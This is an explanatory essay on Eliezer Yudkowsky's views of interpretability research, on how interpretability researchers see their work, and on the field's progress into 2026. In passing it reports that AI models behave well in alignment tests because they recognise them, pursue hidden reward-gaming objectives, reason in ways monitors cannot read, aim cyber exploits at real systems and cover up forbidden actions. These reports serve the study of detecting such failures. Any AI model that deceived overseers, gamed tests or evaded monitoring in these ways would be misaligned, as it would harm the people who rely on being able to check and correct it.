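# Yudkowsky on interpretability research: why he calls it worth funding and not enough

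## What Yudkowsky has said about interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regards interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, as one of the few useful things anyone is doing about the dangers of AI. He has proposed prizes of up to $100 billion for it. He also thinks that the research is far behind the growth in what AI systems can do, and that even if it caught up, people could recognise a dangerous system but still wouldn't know how to build a safe one.

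Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained AI model, beyond what its outputs show. Yudkowsky is interested in it because he expects that AI far smarter than people will, by default, kill everyone. He expects this because he thinks nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend even when it could do otherwise. His praise for interpretability and his doubts about it mostly come from different texts, in which he was answering different questions. Someone who has read only one of them could easily conclude that he is an enthusiast, or that he thinks the research is a waste of time.

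### Why a trained network is opaque

The programmers of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, write a training procedure rather than the rules by which the model chooses its words. The procedure starts with billions of more or less random numbers, called weights. It has the network predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, geography and much else. When someone types a question, the model turns the words into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

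A model's owners can print out every weight and activation, but they can't tell from the printout why the model answered as it did. This is why Yudkowsky keeps calling these systems giant inscrutable matrices (a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers). He came into the field around 2001 and remembers programs whose outputs people could explain. In his telling, the code has since become simpler, while the part that produces the outputs has become harder to understand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed to more everyday problems with this opacity: the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and biologists often gain no insight from the patterns that AI finds in DNA and protein data.

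Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the steps a network computes. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role. Most artificial neurons (the single units in a network) take part in many features, and a feature is spread over many neurons, so researchers have to find the right combinations. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a combination that represented "God" in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons. There are too many combinations to find by hand, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to do it. It learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from that dictionary.

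Features connect to one another. In a network that recognises pictures, features for wheels, windows and car bodies may feed into a feature for cars. A circuit is a connected set of features that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a single property, such as harmful intent. It takes less work than finding circuits because it doesn't require reverse-engineering the network.

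Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the pioneers of this work and the researcher Yudkowsky most often singles out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), the host introduced Olah and described the hope for safety, which is that people could tell from a model's activations when it is trying to deceive the person it is talking to.

### From "far too late" to "unabashedly good"

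In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat from a group of invitees, most of them anonymous. The edited log was published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. When one participant asked how he felt about the AI safety community and its recent growth, he answered "Very grim," then went through the people he thought worth naming.

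Yudkowsky predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that when a dangerous system arrived, people would need to know whether it was plotting to kill everyone, and interpretability researchers would have only an interesting picture of some pattern deep in the model's layers. But he also said that Olah was at least on a path that led to something important, "which makes him exceptional in the field".

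That was a compliment, but by a low standard. Yudkowsky had just said that nearly everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects they knew would succeed, since those yield papers. He complained that he could have predicted the papers' contents. He gave similarly qualified praise to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who he thought was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though he considered them all wrong. He described most of the remaining work as a desert, and added that more money would not obviously help, because it would only produce more bad work. When a participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was, not about the value of solving small problems over decades.

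His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* repeats the doubts without the compliment. It is a numbered list of reasons why advanced AI would kill everyone, which he calls lethalities. Several concern interpretability, and in those he does not mention Olah. In lethality 25 of the revised edition on MIRI's website, he repeats his 2021 complaint, in nearly the same terms, that graphs of where a model directs its attention do not help if one needs to know whether it was planning to kill us. In the lethalities that follow, he says that even good interpretability would not be enough.

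In the list, Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the idea that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI that outperforms all of humanity) is impossible. He writes that people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His claim is about the time and the number of attempts available.

In February 2023 he spoke to a wider audience on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He said in the main episode that the saner research groups could use some money but had no way to use a great deal more, and that he was not sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million (*Full Transcript*, 2023).

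Yudkowsky praised Olah in a follow-up session of listeners' questions, shortly after the episode was released. One of the hosts asked whether people who advance AI, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, are doing something fundamentally bad. Yudkowsky said that some narrow kinds of progress would be good, and that some people in the field were "sort of unabashedly good", for example Olah, who was "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices". An early transcript has a gap where Olah's name belongs. In answering the host's question, Yudkowsky was judging people by whether their work makes the danger worse. He thought Olah's did not, with a small reservation that published findings could help others build stronger models. They did not discuss whether Olah would succeed in time.

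### The prizes

Yudkowsky expressed both halves of this view together in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded in spring 2023, just after *Time* had printed his call for a halt to large AI training runs. Patel asked why, if understanding the inside of these systems was so important, he was not more optimistic about interpretability. Yudkowsky moved his hands slowly to show the pace of interpretability, then very fast to show the pace of capabilities. He had also set up a public prediction market on whether, by 2026, researchers would have found anything at work in a large language model that was not already known in 2006.

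Patel objected that far more effort had gone into building GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, than into interpreting it, and asked how anyone could know that a comparable effort at interpretation would fail. Yudkowsky did not dispute this and asked why the world did not try it. He suggested $10 billion in prizes, then $100 billion, to draw in the young physicists who would otherwise go into string theory or hedge funds. Once researchers had claimed the money for understanding GPT-4, he said, people could return to the question of whether they could build something smarter than themselves and live.

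Yudkowsky called the idea a fond dream, and the figures were not a costed proposal. When Patel later asked whether a government might put $100 billion into alignment after the next model came out, he said he would be shocked. But he seems entirely serious about understanding the existing models first and only then discussing building stronger ones. When Patel asked which current approach to alignment was the most promising, he answered that none was, so the prizes did not mean he had found one he believed in.

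### Why this work and not the rest

The prize proposal looks odd beside *AGI Ruin*, published less than a year before. In that essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a billion dollars pumped into AI safety research could produce "mostly noise", which would drown out the little progress being made elsewhere. In the interview with Patel, he wanted to spend a hundred times as much on interpretability, which is one part of that field.

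Yudkowsky told Patel that interpretability is worth funding because, unlike in much other alignment work, one can look at the results and verify that they are good. This reason is important given what he thinks goes wrong in that other work.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to what he calls the problem of the first critical try. Suppose a method for aligning a superintelligence implies predictions about today's weak systems, and researchers test and confirm them. The builders then scale the system up until only its alignment keeps people safe. If the method first fails at that point, the people who would have learned from the failure are dead, so no safe experiment can settle whether the method works. Argument has not settled such questions either. By his account, effective altruists (a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation, and that funds much AI safety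 research) had spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right. He considers both of them honest, whereas an AI that proposed an alignment scheme might be lying.

A claim in interpretability can be tested safely because it concerns a model that already exists and is too weak to kill anybody. If a researcher says that a certain pattern of activations holds the model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands, a sceptic can alter the pattern and see whether the model now puts the tower in another city. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky drew the same contrast using an example from biology. When an AI predicts how a protein folds, a laboratory can check the answer by crystallography, but there is no comparable way to check a promise that some method will work on a superintelligence.

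This mostly reconciles the two remarks about money. In the passage about the billion dollars, he says the field has no "recognition function" for telling whether progress is real. A funder who cannot tell good work from bad will pay for both, and since bad work is easier to produce, more money means more of it. A prize pays only for a result, so it needs a judge who can recognise one. Interpretability results can be judged this way, but he thinks most alignment work can't be. Connecting the two texts takes a small inference, and he came close to making it himself when he told Patel that alignment had failed to thrive for twenty years except in a few areas where people can verify the work before it kills them, and gave interpretability as his example.

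His answer to Patel is in some tension with his earlier statements. He did not exempt interpretability from his pessimism about money in 2021 or in the 2022 passage, though he had already singled out Olah. Perhaps he always had the exception in mind and Patel's question prompted him to state it, or perhaps he changed his mind a little; the texts fit either explanation.

The argument from checkability works best for small claims. Researchers can test whether a pattern encodes the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they have no such test for "understanding GPT-4". A prize committee would have to decide how much of the model's behaviour an explanation must cover to win, and Yudkowsky did not say how. He plainly would not pay for just any true finding, since he dismissed the real Eiffel Tower result as something from the AI of the 1950s.

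A checked finding about a safe model also doesn't automatically carry over to a dangerous one. Yudkowsky told Patel that systems too weak to kill anyone do not show the same phenomena as systems that can. Because interpretability findings can be checked, a funder can expect real knowledge for the money, which is more than he thinks a funder can expect elsewhere in alignment. But that is no reason to think the knowledge would be enough, and he didn't think it would be. When he listed ways humanity might still escape, he included a planetary effort on interpretability and theory, then added, "I don't actually believe this."

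### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI had by then tried something related on a small scale. Patel suggested that language models might be fairly legible already, because they produce readable reasoning one word at a time. Yudkowsky thought this was dreadful, because the words are still output from a black box. He argued that a model has to predict the planning behind a person's writing to predict what they will write, so the ability to plan must be somewhere in its activations, whether or not any plan appears in the text.

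Yudkowsky granted that it would be "a bit better, maybe" if a model did its thinking in English on a visible scratchpad. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project aimed to encourage language models to do this by recording people thinking aloud while they worked on a storytelling problem and turning the recordings into a dataset. By his account, the project had too little money and too few people, and moved too slowly. He called it a small ray of hope that MIRI had seized, and stressed that MIRI never advertised it as a way to save the world.

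The project dealt with what a model writes, so it was not mechanistic interpretability. But it shows that Yudkowsky will call something worth doing, and worth funding, even when he has little hope that it will work. This helps explain his enthusiasm for interpretability.

### Since 2023

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about how AI companies approach aligning superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11*, part of the book's online supplement, the chapter covers where interpretability fits in, the companies' readiness, and the idea of having AI solve alignment for us. The chapter's title fits Yudkowsky's old contempt for the state of alignment, but it describes the companies' efforts as a whole, so it is little evidence of whether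 he still makes an exception for Olah's kind of work. The supplement is also weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's own opinion than an interview would be, because MIRI credits its communications team with assembling it.

Yudkowsky has clearly changed where he looks for a solution. On Bankless in February 2023, he said that if there was hope, it lay in a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the technical problem. Within weeks he was calling in *Time* for a halt to large training runs, because friends had told him that the public might be open to it. The book is part of that campaign. Announcing it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares said he saw a glimmer of hope in public figures starting to speak openly about the danger. The supplement comes with a draft treaty.

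Yudkowsky's position on interpretability itself hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, except that he became willing to spend money on it. Those remarks are now more than three years old, and he made them about a field that, as he complained to Patel, was still working on models smaller than GPT-2. They don't show what he thinks of interpretability research in 2026.

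## How interpretability researchers see their work's role in safety

Interpretability researchers have mostly explained their hopes to one another, to AI companies and to governments, and seldom to Yudkowsky. Some expect to understand models well enough, and soon enough, to tell a safe one from a dangerous one, while others have dropped that aim and look for partial methods that would catch some problems. Some people who know the field well think it gets far too large a share of AI safety effort. One of them, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, addresses Yudkowsky's lethalities by number and reports that he has tried to refute them and mostly failed.

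### Understanding in time

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described how Olah, then at OpenAI, thought interpretability could help. Olah commented underneath that the account was "pretty accurate" and gave much of the credit for its ideas to the people around *Distill*, an online machine learning journal.

Olah saw four uses. Auditors could look inside a finished model and catch problems before anyone deployed it. People who understood how models work could design them deliberately instead of searching blindly for something that performs well. Trainers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as well as on the answer. The fourth use, "microscope AI", is the most unusual: people would train a model on some subject and then study what it had learned, without ever letting it act in the world. (When Yudkowsky praised Olah in 2023 he used the word the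 other way round, for an instrument pointed at the model.)

Olah compared the goal to decompiling software. Researchers would turn a network back into something like readable computer code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. His colleague Gabriel Goh wrote in the comments that they would know they had succeeded if the readable version could replace the original network with no loss of accuracy, and that they were not interested in an interpretable approximation.

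Olah thought people might still be able to understand models as AI improved. He expected models to become easier to understand for a while, because a system somewhat better than people might use crisp concepts that people recognise. Its concepts would become increasingly alien only as it improved further. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, Olah guessed that it had concepts no human player has. He hoped that people could still grasp them, with more and more effort as systems got stronger. Yudkowsky also says that an advanced AI won't think as people do, so the two disagree about how soon that difference will prevent human researchers from understanding it.

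Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post and thought it gave too little evidence on the strongest objection, that it might not be possible to do this for a powerful system. A network may use humanlike concepts that are still hard to find in its wiring, just as neuroscientists have trouble finding ours in the brain. He suggested Go as a test of the microscope idea. Players had learned a good deal from watching strong programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. Researchers have since done something similar in chess by teaching grandmasters a concept extracted from the program AlphaZero. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this was "a big pain" and the only such case he knew of.

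Yudkowsky's one reservation when he praised Olah was that understanding AI better could also help people build stronger AI. Olah's answer to this concern in 2019 was that the usual methods worked so much better than principled design that interpretability would bring benefits well before it sped up AI development. He said he would be a bit more cautious if that changed. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah went further, arguing that understanding machines first helps you build ones that do what you want, and that any story in which understanding does harm needs extra assumptions. But he expected this reasoning to work badly if AI abilities jump suddenly. Shah's exception is close to the case Yudkowsky worries about, because Yudkowsky thinks builders get only one try once AI reaches a dangerous level.

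In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run he wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has weak points that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, then scan it again.

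Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. He saw this problem and called it a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

To help interpretability mature before powerful AI arrives, Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, adding as an incentive that Anthropic would try to turn it into a commercial advantage. He also invited academics to join in, especially neuroscientists. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He didn't want governments to require interpretability scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require.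 He also supported restricting chip exports to China, because democracies with a lead of a year or two could use part of it to get interpretability ready. Even a two-year delay starting in 2027 would end before 2030, so the plan works only if interpretability meets the 2027 goal or powerful AI arrives later than he feared. Amodei would presumably reply that partial progress still helps, since each advance lets people diagnose more problems.

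Yudkowsky could agree with much of this. He and Amodei both think AI is well ahead of anyone's understanding of it, and Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. But Amodei wrote that people could steer the technology but not stop it, whereas Yudkowsky had spent two years calling for a halt. Yudkowsky had also warned in *AGI Ruin* against something very like the cycle of scanning and retraining, because it may teach a model to evade detection.

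Hubinger now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for the company's staff, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones.

### One safeguard among several

Nanda once shared the larger hope that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model, though he knew they might well fall short. He worked under Olah at Anthropic, and an early success of his own encouraged him. He studied the weights of a small network and worked out how it did modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock). He told 80,000 Hours that he has gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it is a medium one. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, called the most ambitious vision "probably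 dead". Nanda said more mildly that it "just hasn't worked out very well".

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued that neither a model's outputs nor its internals can reliably show whether it is deceptive. He used to accept the argument that people must look inside an AI to know whether to trust it, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but can't so easily fake its internal computations. He objected that interpretability tools are approximate and miss things, and that researchers have no known correct answers to check their findings against. A clever enough system might also arrange its computations so that the known tools can't read them. Showing that a model contains no deception is much harder than finding some, because the deception could sit in whatever part remains unexplained.

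One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this last problem by running only the part they understood. Nanda had doubts, partly because many pieces that each make sense might still combine into something unexpected. But he said his actual concern was whether anyone could get that far, and that if they could, the idea might well help.

Nanda is closer to Yudkowsky than his cheerful tone suggests. In the same post, he was pessimistic about finding reliable safeguards against superintelligence by any method. He thought people could decline to build it, rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or deploy it and "roll the dice". But Nanda puts a lot of weight on the period before superintelligence, when systems may be dangerous but people can still catch many of their misdeeds with imperfect tools. Yudkowsky expects much less from that period,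 while Nanda admits that he can't predict what a huge number of AI researchers might discover in it.

In the interview, Nanda also complicated Yudkowsky's argument from checkability. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have rewritten the stored fact. Later work suggested the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. Nanda still thinks the experiment was good work. But a finding can pass the obvious test and mean less than it seems to, which would make Yudkowsky's prizes harder to judge.

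Nanda therefore wants a collection of imperfect safeguards that don't all fail in the same places. A probe takes so little computation that it can run on every query and pass the suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second AI that reads the first one's written reasoning. Interpretability can also help researchers tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, and it can help them investigate incidents. Nanda's team looked into a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was just very confused.

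In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team had moved over the previous year from complete reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" work on whatever they are well placed to do to make AGI go well. They called the older programme one bet among several and said that its progress had disappointed them.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to translate any set of activations into readable features. They scored each version on how closely it reproduced the original activations while using few features, and the scores improved. But some error always remained, and they had no way to decide how much was acceptable, so they couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. They learned more by trying to use the features. For instance, they had predicted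 that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They still think the method is good at finding things nobody thought to look for.

Nanda's team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are practical tests on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones. Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in the company's alignment tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's group weakened that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, some of the bad behaviour reappeared. The group had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and understood very little else about what was happening in the model. Nanda's team recommends starting with simple methods like this one, or with reading what the model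 writes, and inventing something complicated only if they fail.

Models had also changed. Recent ones show hints of scheming and of gaming their tests, so researchers can study in real systems behavior they could once only imagine. The older techniques work poorly on these models, which reason at length and use other software as they go. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years.

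Yudkowsky would probably approve of the team's insistence on checking, but his complaint that weak systems behave differently from dangerous ones applies to every proxy task. The team accepts that future models will differ qualitatively from today's and that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a proxy task but catch only models that explicitly think "I should lie now." The team still regards proxy tasks as one of its best ways to predict which methods will work later.

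In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that large parts of the safety field no longer even aspire to solve misalignment. He mainly meant other parts of the field, but he saw the pragmatic turn as another step in that direction. He thinks important science usually comes from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict what their theories would be good for. He noted that Yudkowsky no longer finds fundamental progress in understanding intelligence plausible, though Ngo himself still does. Shah replied that many people simply don't believe that everyone dies unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles, and that the vast majority of progress in the world comes in small steps. Shah was answering Ngo, but the view he disputed is very like Yudkowsky's.

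### The case that it is overrated

Two years before the pragmatic turn, Segerie (2023) made a harsher case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He started from Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might help and rejected most of them. He admitted to overstating some claims so that people would argue with them.

His general complaint was that whatever safety researchers want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, they can test a model for deception by trying to provoke it or by checking the model's answers for consistency. He wrote that if DeepMind ever announced that it had discovered deception in a GPT-style model, it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting.

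He was most confident in attacking what Nanda calls enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and inspecting them for dangerous ones. He argued that a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. A system is dangerous because of a high-level ability such as hacking, which can arise from parts that are harmless individually, just as you can't tell from the atoms whether a molecule is poisonous.

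Segerie also drew on Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means to combat deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a model may turn on its makers later without planning it now. A robot that cleans a factory has no plans for what to do in a jungle, so a scan would find none, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power might likewise have no plans to do so. Segerie added the three lethalities that he had mostly failed to refute: optimising against a detector selects for thoughts it can't detect, people can't judge an AI's outputs by inspecting them, and an AI doesn't think as people do.

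Segerie agrees with Yudkowsky about the obstacles but not about funding. He calls the work "commendable" but would rather people worked on other projects, including conceptual work on deception and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. One commenter on his post objected that he had listed these alternatives without arguing that they were valuable. The objection is fair, since whether a field is overrated depends on what else people could be doing. Ngo's point about Newton and Darwin also counts against Segerie's method of asking how each line of research would be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, describes the broader view that analysis is overrated as a "wait and see" position, and says those who hold it should hope that someone else is taking the opposite one.

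Since then, Nanda has accepted a lot of the critique. He agrees that interpretability can't rule out deception, and his team now tries prompting before more elaborate methods. In a comment on Nanda's post about deception, a researcher who works on AI control (ways of using AI safely even if it is scheming) wrote that the emphasis on interpretability had dismayed them for years. They doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people, or would help anyone deploy a model they already knew was scheming. Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems, commented that Google DeepMind's change of course was "entirely foreseeable". He partly blamed the community's worship of genius, naming Olah.

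### The teams in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has now made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research that should help with safety either immediately or within six to eighteen months.

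Nanda's team had stressed its disappointment with the old methods, while Lindsey put more emphasis on how badly Anthropic needs a way to look inside its models. Safety staff rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but more of the reasoning now goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Segerie's general complaint, because the methods he preferred in 2023 work only while a model's words and behaviour show that something is wrong.

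Lindsey also pointed to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that interpretability researchers would be unable to answer nearly the same question.

With Amodei's target year weeks away, Anthropic's team is working on monitors for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing the causes of bad behaviour, alongside more basic science. This work might still meet his goal of detecting most problems, since that may not require understanding the whole model. But it is far from the readable program that Olah and Goh had in mind in 2019.

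In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* described talks about OpenAI possibly acquiring or partnering with the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire who coined the term "microscope AI".

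## Has interpretability kept pace with AI capabilities?

In item 25 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on" inside a neural network. The following spring, he told Patel that interpretability researchers were still working on models smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, even though GPT-4 was already in use.

Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-2 was a little unfair. In the same conversation, he brought up an experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. That model, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights, while the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. But he was right about most attempts to find circuits. That spring, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2.

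### Whether "no idea" was true

Critics objected that researchers had been publishing partial analyses of neural networks for years, and that Yudkowsky must have known this. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had repeatedly praised such work in public, so he was not denying that it existed. Still, the defender said, nobody could write by hand the algorithms a large model has learned. One critic replied that most knowledge would fail that test, because someone can know a video game well enough to edit its saved files without being able to build the game.

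The critics are right about the literal claim, but according to someone who had discussed it with him, Soares was comparing these networks with systems that engineers design, not saying that people had zero understanding of them. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to his and Yudkowsky's book, makes the comparison with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its builders knew what every number in it meant and roughly what changing one would do. Nobody knows this for a language model, even though, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out, its weights and activations provide more data than any neuroscientist has to work with.

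Some people have instead exaggerated the progress of interpretability. The book's supplement says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Nanda answered that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher who did early work in the field at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work. This is close to what Yudkowsky says.

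### The bet on 2026

Yudkowsky told Patel that he had quantified the gap by opening a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. In the market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, he asked whether anyone would have "transparency into any useful internal pattern within a Large Language Model" whose semantics, meaning what the pattern represents, "would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006". He picked 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning, and the outcome depends on his judgment.

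Yudkowsky does not think the Eiffel Tower result shows that interpretability has kept pace, because AI pioneers could already represent such a fact by typing in something like in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J could also give directions to the relocated tower, which he saw as the new part, but the researchers had not found out how it produced them.

Yudkowsky ruled out several other findings in advance. If someone found that a model stores places as coordinates on a map, he would call it a mighty triumph, but it wouldn't count, because video games had used coordinates long before 2006. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found such coordinates in Llama 2 models later in 2023. He also ruled out standard statistical methods and algorithms that neuroscientists already knew. When a commenter asked for a behaviour whose explanation would count, Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person."

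The commenter had hoped for something narrower, because he wanted to do the research himself and win the bet. He was studying small models that play chess, but suspected that they wouldn't qualify, since people already knew how to build chess engines. Another trader wondered whether a model might turn out to consist entirely of a dozen familiar parts in a new arrangement. A third nominated scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with size and training. Those are new since 2006, but they don't describe a model's internal workings. Perhaps the closest candidate was a paper that reverse-engineered what it presented as a novel optimisation algorithm, but in a simplified network, not a large language model.

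Traders have mostly sided with Yudkowsky. Commenters bought shares in a positive outcome at prices between 26% and 46%. Yudkowsky's market stood at 26% with 789 traders at some point after January 2025, at 20% with 799, and at 11% with 802. The number of traders grows over time, so the price seems to have been falling. The market was still open at 11%, and its deadline is now weeks away. Yudkowsky had bet on a negative outcome but sold his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The price also reflects traders' guesses about how strictly he will judge.

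The market is an imperfect measure of whether interpretability has kept up. It could resolve against researchers who had explained a whole model in terms of familiar parts, or in their favor if they found one small novelty while most of the model remained unexplained. Yudkowsky explained that he expected nobody to have "any inkling" of the cognition that lets language models do so much more than the AI of 2006. Whether anyone does is a better question, and the research since then bears on it more directly.

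### What researchers found in larger models

In May 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest had a dictionary of 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model started saying it was the bridge. The dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations but had large gaps. For instance, Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Amodei later wrote that even a small model probably contains a billion or more concepts.

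A month later, OpenAI published a similar dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, the model Yudkowsky had wanted to offer prizes for understanding. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even this result overstates how well GPT-4 was understood, because the approximation used every feature in the dictionary, including those that nobody could explain.

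Within about a year of the Patel interview, interpretability researchers had gone from studying GPT-2 to studying GPT-4, so Yudkowsky's complaint about model size was out of date. But they had found many parts of these models without learning much about how the parts worked together.

In circuit tracing work published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation and followed how one feature activated the next. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, it answered "Sacramento". In rhyming verse, features for candidate rhymes were often active before the model started a line, and it composed the line to end on one of them.

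The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the model's computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse.

The rhyming result shows how the wording of Yudkowsky's market differs from its purpose. Choosing a target and working back from it is planning, which AI researchers understood long before 2006, so he could reasonably rule that the result doesn't count. But AI in 2006 couldn't write a decent rhyming couplet on a topic you chose, and it seems fair to say this finding gives us an inkling of how Claude does it.

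More recent findings raise the same difficulty. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives chunks of text rather than individual letters, so it has to track how many characters each chunk adds. They found that it represents the running count as a position along a curve, with different features active on different stretches. They compared these features to place cells, neurons known since the 1970s that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes other tidy shapes inside language models, such as loops for the days of the week and the months of the year. These are discoveries about what the models contain, but a scientist from 2006 would have recognised most of what these shapes represent.

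Google DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders partly because of results it published in March 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while detectors built from autoencoder features did worse. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The probe is useful, but it doesn't show how the model recognises harm.

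The same month, Anthropic published an auditing game. It had trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, where Anthropic had planted documents describing the errors. The game shows that auditors do better with inside access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, since a real hidden objective may not come with documents that describe it.

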